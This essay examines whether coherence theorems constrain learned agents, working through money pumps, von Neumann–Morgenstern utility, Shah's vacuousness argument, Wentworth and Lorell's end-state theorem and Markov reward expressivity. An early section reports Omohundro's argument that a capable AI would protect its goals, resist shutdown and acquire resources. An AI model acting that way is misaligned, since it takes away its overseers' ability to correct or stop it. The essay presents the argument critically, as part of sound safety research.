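# Whether coherence theorems constrain learned agents in partially observed, reversible or physical environments

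## What coherence theorems claim and how behaviour is modelled

A typical coherence theorem in decision theory lists a few consistency conditions and shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is. Informal accounts usually add that an agent that breaks the conditions ends up worse off, by its own standards, than it needed to be. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have used these results to predict what very capable AI systems will be like, reasoning that a capable system would not go on harming its own interests for nothing. That prediction depends on whether coherence alone gives an observer any idea of what an agent will do. This in turn depends on what the utility function may take into account and which situations count as the same. Even within a single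 environment, coherence can rule out a good deal of behaviour under one choice of these assumptions and none under another.

### From circular preferences to advanced AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He described someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever reaching a better position. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) credits Omohundro with a variant about wasted taxi rides between San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose, and illustrates the loss with an example about pizza.

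Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar. A trader offers to swap her mushroom slice for pineapple for one cent, then the pineapple for onion for free, then the onion for mushroom, also for free. She accepts each trade because she prefers what she is offered to what she has. She ends up with the mushroom slice she started with and 99 cents. If her preferences don't change, she will lose the whole dollar after a hundred rounds. Decision theorists call this a money pump. In Yudkowsky's terms, the customer has followed a dominated strategy, because she would have done strictly better by keeping her slice and her cent.

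The money pump works only if the customer values money, or at least the time she spends swapping slices. Her preference for pineapple over mushroom must be worth a cent to her, and the mushroom slice she ends with must be, for her purposes, the same as the one she started with. Even then, the argument leaves her tastes almost entirely open, because any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would protect her from the pump.

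Yudkowsky extends the idea from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with and the same number of oranges. No fixed exchange rate is consistent with all three trades. Here too, the conclusion that she did badly assumes that she would like more apples.

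*Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the theorems' general form: an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some particular way, "or else penalty Y happens". A coherence *argument* infers from such theorems that if the process that made an AI powerful has also removed every self-defeating pattern a human could spot, the AI will look to humans as though it has consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that people could not see the remaining lapses of a mind much stronger than theirs.

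Omohundro drew bolder conclusions. He expected a self-improving system to look for all its vulnerabilities, even those no competitor is yet exploiting, and to remove them where this would not take too many resources. In the limit, he argued, it would behave as a rational economic agent, and so would protect its utility function, resist being switched off and acquire resources, even if all it wanted was to play chess. However, he assumes that the chess robot has a goal rather than deriving this from a theorem, since his talk defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world.

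### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem in the family dates from the 1940s. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for a finite set of outcomes and for lotteries, which are probability distributions over those outcomes. It has four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles like the pizza customer's. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of preference when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that the preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when the expected utility of *L*, which is the average of *u* under *L*, is at least as high as that of *M*. The function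 is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem relates only preferences that an agent holds at one moment. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem does not mention dominated strategies or exploitation. Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses requires a further argument about a sequence of choices.

Yudkowsky gives an example for independence, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip in which heads pays nothing, so the two preferences together violate independence. Suppose a switch is set to the $1 million option, and a coin flip will decide whether the game takes place. Before the flip, the player pays a cent to move the switch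 to $5 million. If the coin comes up tails, the game goes ahead and she pays another cent to move the switch back. She would have saved two cents by leaving it alone. The story assumes that the player reconsiders from scratch after the flip. A player who settled on the $5 million gamble beforehand and stuck to it would pay one cent and get the gamble she paid for.

Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, does deal directly with strategies for agents that act on observations. In Arbital's summary, an agent could follow any non-dominated strategy by starting from consistent probabilities and updating them by Bayes's rule. But the theorem takes a utility function on outcomes as given, so it constrains only how an agent should pursue what it values.

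### A small model of behaviour over time

To determine which behaviour coherence rules out, we need a model of behaviour. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent sees the full state of the world and takes an action. The next state depends only on that state and action, possibly with some randomness. The agent's policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Levine's version is more general because his agent receives only partial observations and chooses actions based on its history, which is everything it has seen and done so far.

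Omohundro's taxi passenger fits into a small MDP with three states: San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose. In each city the passenger can stay for another hour or ride to the next one, from San Francisco to Berkeley, from Berkeley to San Jose, and from San Jose back to San Francisco. Each step has a reward, a number that measures how good the step is. Suppose the reward is 1 for every hour that begins in Berkeley and 0 for every other hour.

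If the process never ends, total reward can be infinite, so later rewards are usually discounted. Reward that arrives one step later is multiplied by a fraction γ below 1, reward two steps later by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, a passenger who stays in Berkeley forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of a state is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. From San Francisco, the best plan is to ride to Berkeley and stay, which gives a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. San Jose is two rides from Berkeley, so its value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

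These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. It expresses the best achievable value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here *R(s, a)* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *T(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that state *s′* comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the taxi world each action has one certain result, so the sum has a single term. The equation turns a question about an endless future into a comparison one step deep:

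| City | Stay now, then act optimally | Ride now, then act optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29 |
| San Francisco | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| San Jose | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks an action that reaches the maximum. The optimal policy here is to stay in Berkeley and ride from anywhere else.

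By contrast, a passenger who starts in Berkeley and always rides earns 1 every third hour, for a discounted total of about 3.7 out of a possible 10. She may not care about Berkeley, but if rewards depend only on the city, endless riding is optimal only when all three cities give the same reward, in which case every other policy is optimal too. Otherwise, staying in the city that gives the highest reward earns that reward every hour, while riding in circles passes through all three cities and so earns less at least once per lap.

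To *rationalise* a policy is to find values or rewards, not all equal, for which that policy is optimal. If they were all equal, every policy would be optimal. A coherence condition is *vacuous* when every policy satisfies it. Requiring behaviour to maximise rewards on cities is not vacuous in this world, because no such rewards rationalise the circling policy.

### Shah's argument

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the condition in the usual coherence argument is vacuous. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to taking action *a* after history *h* (everything up to the present moment) if the policy would take that action there, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, so over ten steps it scores 10, while an agent that departs from the policy even once scores at most 9. The policy therefore maximises this utility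 function. If a run can end early, the construction needs a small change, because a single deviation might lengthen the run and so increase the total score. Awarding no points after the first deviation fixes this.

The construction works for the circling passenger, and for the pizza customer if she values a history full of swaps. It also works for agents that hardly seem to want anything, such as Shah's examples of a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarises the reasoning in three steps: coherence arguments exclude no behaviour; behaviour without a goal is therefore consistent with them; so they do not imply that an agent has goals.

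This is hard to fault mathematically, but it is rather trivial. The utility function merely restates the policy, and nobody could write it down without already knowing what the agent does. This is a problem for the coherence argument. If even an agent that twitches at random maximises some utility function, an observer who learns that an advanced AI does too has learned nothing about whether the AI will gather resources or resist being switched off.

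Shah thought it likely that people would build goal-directed systems, and he did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe. He also accepted that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals in the ordinary sense. But he argued that these expectations rest on facts about people, economics and training, not on a theorem. He did not dismiss the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which settles how to choose among gambles for an agent that already has probabilistic beliefs and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. In later exchanges, he agreed that coherence can yield predictions about a particular system once someone has specified which resources are scarce and what goals the system would use them to pursue.

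An obvious reply is that nobody would build the twitching robot, and that training that grades results would soon remove a preference for going in pointless circles. This may well be right, and AI Impacts sees some pressure in this direction, though of unknown strength. But the reply depends on a claim about training, which is the kind of premise Shah found missing.

### What utility may depend on

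The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any finite set of outcomes, and whoever uses it chooses the set. Levine gives the example of complete trajectories, which are whole courses of events from start to finish. Yudkowsky usually has something narrower in mind, such as slices of pizza, pieces of fruit or lives saved. Even in the taxi world, a passenger who makes ten choices from a given starting city can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. A utility function over histories assigns a value to each one separately, so it can rank any of them highest. A utility function over the city where she ends up has only three values for all 1,024 histories.

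In an intermediate case, rewards may depend on the action as well as the city. A reward of 1 for every ride and 0 for every stay then makes endless circling optimal, with a total of 10. The same method can make any policy that fixes one action per city optimal, so with this one added variable the condition no longer rules out any such policy.

The way a model divides the world into states can have the same effect. If rewards again depend only on the state, but the state includes whether the passenger has a fresh taxi receipt, then "Berkeley with a receipt" and "Berkeley without a receipt" are different states. A reward of 1 for every state with a fresh receipt and 0 for the others makes circling optimal again, although the passenger travels exactly as before. Whether her behaviour is incoherent therefore depends on whether the model treats the two Berkeley states as the same state.

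The pizza customer raises the same issue. An observer who sees her take pineapple over mushroom, and later mushroom over onion, can infer what economists call her revealed preferences. To conclude that those preferences are cyclic, the observer must also assume that mushroom pizza after two swaps is the same option as mushroom pizza before any. Yudkowsky meets this problem in the Allais case, where a player might say that she values the feeling of certainty. He objects that a minute's comfort matters too little to weigh against millions of dollars, which is a judgement about what is worth wanting rather than a claim that her preference is mathematically improper. A coherence theorem has content only once someone has fixed what utility may depend on and which situations count as the same.

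## A fully observed world in which only the final state has value

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell assumed that utility depends only on the state of the world at a fixed final time. They treated situations with the same state at the same time as identical, however the agent got there. They then proved that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. The coherence condition is therefore not vacuous in this world, and the proof involves no traders or lost money. How much behaviour the condition rules out depends largely on what an agent may do when two options are equally good.

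### Opposite choices and equal values

The setting is a deterministic MDP, which means that each action has one certain result. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state, and there is no reward before the end. Given values for the final states, we can compute backwards how good every earlier state is. A state one step before the end is worth as much as the best final state within its reach. A state two steps before the end is worth as much as the best state it can move to next, and so on:

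V(s, t) = max over states s′ reachable from s in one step of V(s′, t + 1)

This is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting. A policy is optimal exactly when every move leads to a state with the highest value among the states reachable in one move.

Now suppose that two different states both allow the agent to move to either A or B at time *t*, and that the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. Choosing A is optimal only if V(A, t) is at least V(B, t), and choosing B is optimal only if V(B, t) is at least V(A, t), so both choices can be optimal only if the two values are equal. If the policy then goes from A to the final state X, and from B to the final state Y, X and Y must also be equal in value, because an optimal policy always gets the best result still available. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern of choices an inconsistent revealed preference between X and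 Y.

If X must equal Y, and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z, even if the policy never makes opposite choices between X and Z. When a chain of these equalities links every final state, all final states must have the same value. The simplest case is a policy of always staying put in a world where the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. Whichever state the agent is in, it chooses that state over all the others, so no state can have a higher value than any other.

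For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell group together final states that must have equal values. They then rank one group above another if the policy ever chooses a state in the first when it could have had a state in the second. If each state's value is the rank of its group, the policy is optimal. This works only if the choices between groups never form a cycle. They think this holds because a cycle would be a further inconsistency.

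### Cycles and arrows

The theorem is correct only if preference cycles of any length count as inconsistent. An example from Wentworth's earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024) shows why. An agent with a cookie swaps it for a carrot when it could have kept the cookie. With a carrot, it swaps for pizza, and with pizza, it swaps for a cookie. If these are the only three states, each offers only these two options, and the agent has one decision to make, then each pair of foods comes up in only one state. The agent therefore never makes opposite choices between the same two options, and its preferences contain no inconsistency on a literal reading of the definition. Yet the carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three must be equal in value.

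Suppose that, for every state and time, we draw an arrow from the final state the policy reaches from there to every other final state the agent could have reached instead. Each arrow means "worth at least as much as". The policy is optimal for some set of final-state values that are not all equal exactly when at least one final state cannot be reached from another by following the arrows.

Values can never rise along an arrow, so two final states must have equal value if paths of arrows lead both ways between them. If such paths connect every pair of final states, all the values must be equal. Otherwise, there are two final states X and Y with no path of arrows from X to Y. We can assign the value 0 to X and every state reachable from X along arrows, and the value 1 to all other final states, including Y. No arrow leads from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, so the policy never ends at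 0 when it could have ended at 1, and is therefore optimal.

In the cookie example, the arrows run from carrot to cookie, from cookie to pizza and from pizza back to carrot. They form a cycle, so the policy fails the test. Every policy passes in some worlds, such as one with two sealed regions and no state that gives access to both, because no arrow crosses between the regions.

Economists use a similar graph to test whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) draws an arrow from each basket of goods the shopper bought to every other observed basket she passed over for it, and counts her behaviour as rational only if the graph has no cycles. This test is much stricter than the one for end-state values, which allows even a large cycle as long as it leaves out some final state.

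The difference comes from what each side assumes about value. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that any set of purchases fits a utility function that gives every basket the same value. Economists exclude this case by assuming that the shopper prefers more to less. If she buys one basket when another was strictly cheaper, she must strictly prefer the one she bought, since she could have bought the cheaper one and had money left for more. A cycle that contains such a purchase is a contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that the values are not all the same, so a cycle just means that the states on it have equal value.

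Adding an assumption about what is better can make the test very powerful. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who faces two equally likely states of the world. For the same money, she can buy a claim that pays 1 unit in the first state or one that pays 2 units in the second, and she buys the first claim. On its own, this purchase fits a utility function that increases in both payments. But if we also assume that she prefers a larger payment to a smaller one with the same probability, this one purchase is enough to refute the model. An observer willing to assume that an AI system always prefers more money or energy could draw similarly strong conclusions from a few of its choices, but the coherence theorem does not supply that assumption.

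### Three positions on a ring

Suppose an agent stands on a ring of three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It decides once whether to move forward one place (+1), move back one place (−1) or stay (0). It can get from any position to any other in one move. A policy picks one of the three actions for each of the three starting positions, so there are 3³ = 27 policies.

If the agent always moves forward, it ends at 1 from 0, at 2 from 1 and at 0 from 2. It could have ended at any position from each start, so arrows lead from each position to both of the others, and all three values must be equal. The same is true of any policy that takes the three starts to three different final positions. There are six such policies: always moving forward, always moving back, always staying, and the three that exchange two positions and stay at the third.

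An agent that stays at 0, stays at 1 and moves forward from 2 to 0 never ends at position 2, so no arrows lead out of that position. Its policy is optimal if positions 0 and 1 are worth 1 each and position 2 is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to all eighteen policies that use exactly two final positions. Three more policies always end at the same position wherever they start, and they are optimal if that position is worth the most. In total, 21 of the 27 policies are optimal for some non-uniform values.

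This count assumes that an agent may choose freely between equally good options. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers both this *free-tie rule* and a stricter one, which we can call the *random-tie rule*. Under the random-tie rule, an agent must randomise whenever several options tie for best. None of the 27 policies randomises, so each choice must be strictly better than the alternatives. This rules out the agent that stays at both 0 and 1, because position 0 would have to be worth both more and less than position 1. Only the three policies with a single destination remain.

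| Final positions the policy uses | Number of policies | Free-tie rule | Random-tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exactly two | 18 | Optimal for some non-uniform values | Excluded |
| Only one | 3 | Optimal for some non-uniform values | Optimal for some non-uniform values |

The rules also give different results for the food example. No values fit the policy under the random-tie rule, because a cookie would have to be worth more than itself. Under the free-tie rule, the cookie, carrot and pizza must have equal values, but if the world also contains cakes and apples, these may be worth more or less than the other three.

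### How much the tie rule matters

The gap between the rules grows quickly with the size of the world. Suppose there are *n* states, the agent can get from any of them to any other in one step, and it has one decision to make. There are then *n*ⁿ possible policies. Under the free-tie rule, the theorem excludes only the *n*! policies that lead to a different final state from each starting state. The excluded share, *n*!/*n*ⁿ, is 22% for three states, just under 4% for five, and about 0.04% for ten. Under the random-tie rule, the theorem allows only *n* policies, one for each possible destination, which is 10 out of 10 billion when there are ten states.

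So the same theorem excludes almost nothing or almost everything, depending on a detail that most discussions of coherence omit. Neither result is a good measure of how much we should infer about an agent from its coherence.

The free-tie rule is too permissive. A policy picked at random in the ten-state world leaves, on average, about 3.5 of the ten final states unused. Giving those states the value 0 and the rest the value 1 makes the policy optimal. Saying that such an agent maximises utility therefore means only that it never ends up in a few of the states. The proof with arrows shows that whenever any non-uniform values rationalise a policy, some assignment of just 0s and 1s does too.

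The random-tie rule has the opposite fault, which becomes clear if the agent on the ring has two decisions instead of one. Suppose it wants to end at position 0. It can get there on the last move from anywhere, so all three options for its first move tie, and the rule requires it to choose among them at random. Every deterministic policy therefore breaks the rule, even one that always reaches the goal by going straight to position 0 and staying there.

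A more sensible strict rule would require only that the final state be strictly better than any other the agent could have reached. The arrows must then form no cycles at all. A close counterpart in economics is the strong axiom of revealed preference, which, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, characterises shoppers who have a single best basket at any prices and budget. On the ring, this rule again allows only policies that always end in the same position, but it allows any first move. It also rules out indifference between any two final states that the agent sometimes chooses between, which is a strong assumption about a world described in any detail.

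### Checking values without knowing the goal

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* started from a different question, whether someone could find mistakes in an agent's stored values without knowing what it wants. Wentworth illustrates this with a game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player chooses one of four operations: double the number if it is divisible by 5 and otherwise leave it alone; add 2; subtract 1; or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. An operation that would take the number outside the range does nothing. The player's points depend only on the final number.

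An efficient program for this game keeps a table of the best achievable score from each number at each turn. Each entry before the last column must equal the highest entry in the next column among the numbers reachable in one operation. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. If these numbers have scores of 4, 9, 2 and 7 on turn 6, the entry for 23 on turn 5 must be 9. If it is 11, at least one of these five entries is wrong. We can detect this from these entries alone, without knowing which final numbers earn points, because the goal directly sets only the last column. The consistency conditions depend only on the rules of the game, so they are the same for every goal.

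This could be useful for studying trained systems, since some of them learn to estimate the value of each situation and then choose the action with the highest estimate. A system whose estimates fail the consistency check can still maximise a utility function over final states, although Wentworth argues that it cannot. For example, adding 100 to every entry for turn 5 makes the table inconsistent but doesn't change the player's choices, because each choice only compares entries for the same turn. Errors in stored values matter only if they change what the agent does. Wentworth's second test, which looks for consistent values that fit a policy, avoids this problem and also works for agents that store no values.

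### Nearly optimal agents

Wentworth and Lorell say the result extends easily to policies that come within some small amount ε of the best achievable value. If such a policy makes opposite choices between A and B, the values of A and B differ by at most ε. This is their reply to the common complaint that coherence theorems apply only to perfect agents, while real agents make mistakes.

Longer cycles allow larger differences in value, because each arrow now means "worth at least as much, to within ε", and the errors add up along the path. If the agent in the food example may lose up to ε in each swap, the pizza can be worth 0, the carrot ε and the cookie 2ε. The agent then loses ε when it swaps the cookie for the carrot and another ε when it swaps the carrot for the pizza. With *n* final states, the best and worst can differ by as much as (*n* − 1)ε.

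Allowing small errors can weaken the theorem considerably. Imagine 101 prizes worth 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. An agent makes one decision, whether to keep its prize or swap it for the next one down. If it has the worst prize, it can swap that for the best. An agent that always swaps makes choices that form a single cycle through all 101 prizes, so its policy is exactly optimal only if they all have the same value. Yet it never loses more than 0.01, which is 1% of the difference between the best prize and the worst, so an observer who allows errors of that size could not rule out the policy. If the agent makes ten decisions and swaps every time, it can lose up to 0.10, so repeated mistakes are easier to detect than single ones.

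We also don't know how large an ε to allow. Doubling all the end-state values doubles the agent's losses without changing its behaviour, so a given ε means little until we know the range of values. Economists can avoid this problem because they can measure shoppers' mistakes in money. Dziewulski and colleagues note that real purchases very often violate the exact consistency conditions. The most common measure of how severe these violations are, which the economist Sydney Afriat introduced in 1973, is based on spending. If a shopper scores 0.95, her purchases fit a model in which she may overlook better baskets that would have cost between 95% and 100% of what she spent, but never better baskets that would have cost less than that. We have no comparable measure for an arbitrary set of final states.

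### What the theorem takes for granted

One objection is that Wentworth and Lorell assume what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from preferences and derives a utility function. Their toy theorem starts with values for outcomes and characterises the policies that maximise them, so it skips the step where money-pump arguments would normally be used.

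Other work starts from weaker assumptions. The economist Peter Hammond studied planning in decision trees and showed that a condition he calls prerationality holds exactly when preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a related principle for choice under uncertainty. With some further conditions, including continuity, this leads to expected utility. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* starts with any agent whose behaviour depends only on the lotteries available to it, including one that always picks the option with an expected value closest to 12. To conclude that the agent maximises expected utility, the paper adds a further condition, reflective stability, which means roughly that the agent would not want to change how it chooses.

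The objection is only partly right. The toy theorem doesn't require the agent to have an internal utility function. The version with arrows starts from the agent's choices and constructs values that fit them, or shows that none exist. But those values contain much less information than a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Because the result of every action is certain, only the ranking of final states matters, and squaring a set of positive values would leave the same policies optimal. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how an agent treats risk or what probabilities it assigns. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the lack of uncertainty is the main reason to call the theorem a toy, and that their proof fails once the agent can't see the full state.

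A more serious difficulty is that a policy can fail the test without the agent losing anything. For example, someone who always keeps whatever food she has will fail it. Keeping a cookie when she could have a carrot reveals that the cookie is worth at least as much to her. She would also keep the carrot over a pizza and the pizza over the cookie, so her choices form a cycle, and the theorem excludes her policy just as it excludes constant swapping. But no trader can take money from her, because she never trades. She may be unable to compare the three foods and see no reason to give up the one she has. In that case, her preferences are incomplete, and there is no ranking by which she does worse than she could.

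Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which an agent has whatever else we say about its preferences. They also see it as an advantage that their proof doesn't use money pumps, because critics often object that nobody will actually try to exploit an AI system in this way. But money pumps also gave agents a reason to avoid incoherence. Without them, the theorem shows that some policies do not maximise any non-uniform end-state values, but a capable agent following one of these policies need not have a motive to change.

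### Optimisation at a distance

Wentworth and Lorell mean their theorem to support a narrower claim, that coherence is a nontrivial requirement for agents that optimise "at a distance", meaning agents whose present decisions serve to bring about some much later state of the world. If a system's behaviour does not fit any non-uniform end-state values, we can still describe it as maximising utility, but mostly for short-range objectives. They compare this to electric fields. A physicist who can put charges anywhere can produce any field, but the possible fields in a region without charges are much more restricted. Similarly, coherence restricts a policy only at times when nothing the agent directly values is at stake, because any policy can be optimal if every step may carry its own reward.

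This distance is in time. In a September 2025 discussion under *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*, a post about what makes an agent resemble a utility maximiser, Wentworth said that he usually thinks of distance in both space and time, but that the toy theorem only "somewhat" justifies the claim about time.

The theorem doesn't necessarily restrict early decisions just because the final state is far in the future. Suppose the agent on the ring has a hundred decisions to make. It can reach any position on its last move, so under the free-tie rule the theorem doesn't restrict the first 99. An early decision matters only if it permanently rules out some final states. Even irreversible decisions would reveal no inconsistency in a world where no two courses of events ever lead to the same state.

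A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* objected that an agent can do something other than consistently pursue a distant goal or behave like a rock. Someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act honourably the whole time. He may plan well for the long term, but he would turn down the fastest route to solvency if it involved cheating a friend. His choices may seem inconsistent if we look only at his final bank balance, but they make sense if his conduct along the way also has value.

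## A world that can pay reward at every step

The usual way to model someone who cares about his conduct along the way, like the honourable debtor, is to give a reward at every step. How much behaviour coherence then rules out depends on whether the reward can depend on actions or only on states. Every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some reward that can depend on actions, but if the reward depends only on states, some policies are optimal only when it is constant.

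### Paying an agent for what it does anyway

Shah's construction also works without histories, for any policy π that fixes one action for each state. Let the reward *R(s, a)* be 1 if *a* is the action that π takes in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum because no single reward is higher than 1. An agent that departs from π in some state receives 0 for that step, so its total from there is at most γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1. Therefore π is the only policy that is optimal in every state.

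Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that any positive rewards for the observed actions and zero for the rest would be consistent with what the agent does. The proof does not depend on where the actions lead, so the same reward makes π optimal in every world with those states and actions. An agent that maximises it does not need to look ahead.

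The result covers only deterministic policies. An agent that picks between two actions by tossing a coin can be optimal only if the two are equally good, and then always taking one of them is optimal too.

### Rewards on states alone

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, linear inequalities define this set.

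*R* is the list of rewards, one per state, and *V* is the list of values the agent gets by following π. *P*_π is the table of transition probabilities under π, and *P*_a is the same table for an agent that takes action *a* in every state. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is *V* = *R* + γ*P*_π*V*, so *V* = (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on it. As Songhwai Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, the reward for the present state drops out of this comparison, because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. Only the prospects matter:

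(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*

A constant reward always satisfies this because it makes all prospects equally good. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell called *degeneracy* and regarded as a key difficulty.

Some policies, such as the taxi passenger's endless circling, are optimal only if the reward is constant. Riding from San Francisco is optimal only if Berkeley is worth at least as much as San Francisco, and the same goes for each of the other two rides. These three inequalities form a circle, so all three values must be equal. Since each reward is a city's value minus the discounted value of the next city, the rewards must be equal too. A passenger who never rides reverses all three inequalities, so the rewards must again be equal.

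The other six of the eight policies in the taxi world fit some non-constant reward. For any city values *V*, the reward *R* = *V* − γ*P*_π*V* produces those values, so a policy fits a non-constant reward exactly when some non-constant values make each of its moves a best move. In a world without chance, we can check this with the arrows from the end-state theorem. The counts are also the same as before, and on the ring of three positions, state rewards received forever exclude the same six policies.

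Rewarding an agent at every step therefore does not by itself make coherence vacuous. Even state rewards that changed from hour to hour would not make the passenger's circling coherent, because the same three inequalities would apply to the values at each hour. Wentworth and Lorell's remark that any policy can be optimal if every step has its own reward is true only if the reward can depend on the agent's move.

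### Sparse rewards

In a state where no action earns a reward, the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = γ · max V(s′). Apart from the discount factor γ, this is the same rule as in a world where only the final state is rewarded. So coherence again constrains the agent to some extent in such states.

Suppose a bus line runs in a circle of 12 stops, and at each step a passenger can stay or move one stop in either direction. There are 3¹² = 531,441 policies. If one stop gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, an optimal passenger takes the shorter way to that stop and stays there. Two policies are optimal, because both ways are equally short from the opposite stop. An observer who knows that only one stop gives a reward, but not which one, can still exclude all but 24 policies. If several stops give rewards, the passenger may head for any whose reward justifies the trip, but she can't wait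 or turn back at the unrewarded stops along the way.

A single penalty is much less informative. If one stop gives a reward of −1 and the others give 0, the passenger only has to leave that stop and stay away from it. This constrains her only at that stop and its two neighbours, and two of her three moves are acceptable at each. So (2/3)³ of policies, or about 30%, are optimal.

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by preferring simple rewards. Among the rewards that fit, they chose one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones, and they added a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which favours zeros. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows one of their reward functions, in which only one state has a nonzero reward. Preferring simple rewards is a sensible way for an observer to choose among explanations, but coherence does not require an agent to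 care about only a few things.

### Several policies at once

So far the reward has had to account for only one policy, but a designer may want to tell an agent more, for instance that several ways of doing a job are equally acceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which such instructions a Markov reward can convey. A Markov reward depends on the present state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. In the paper, a task is a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a given length. Under the main definition, a reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same optimal value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.

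The central example has two states and two actions, A and B. The agent alternates between the states whatever it does. The four policies are AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the action in the starting state. The designer wants the first three to be equally good and BB to be worse. If AA and AB have equal value, A and B must earn the same reward in the second state. If AA and BA have equal value, A and B must earn the same reward in the starting state. But then BB is just as good as the others, so no Markov reward can make it worse.

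A looser standard would allow the acceptable policies to differ in value as long as they are all better than the rest. The designer can meet it by giving a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. For other tasks, no rewards meet even this standard. Suppose the agent should use each action in exactly one state, so that AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not. Whatever the rewards, the values of AB and BA add up to the same total as those of AA and BB, because both pairs use each action once in each state. AB and BA therefore can't both be better than AA and BB. For similar reasons, no rewards can express an instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

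Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues tested small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They checked each set with a linear program, which efficiently finds a matching reward or shows that none exists.

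These results limit the tasks a designer can specify, but not the behaviour an observer might see. An agent that always follows AB is consistent with a Markov reward. A conflict arises only if someone also requires that BA be equally good and AA worse, and the agent's behaviour never reveals such a judgement. The one single-policy task that Abel and colleagues found inexpressible involves a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same value from the start, so no reward can separate them.

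Richer kinds of reward remove the limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering of policies that a reward machine, which adds a small memory of past events, can produce but no Markov reward can.

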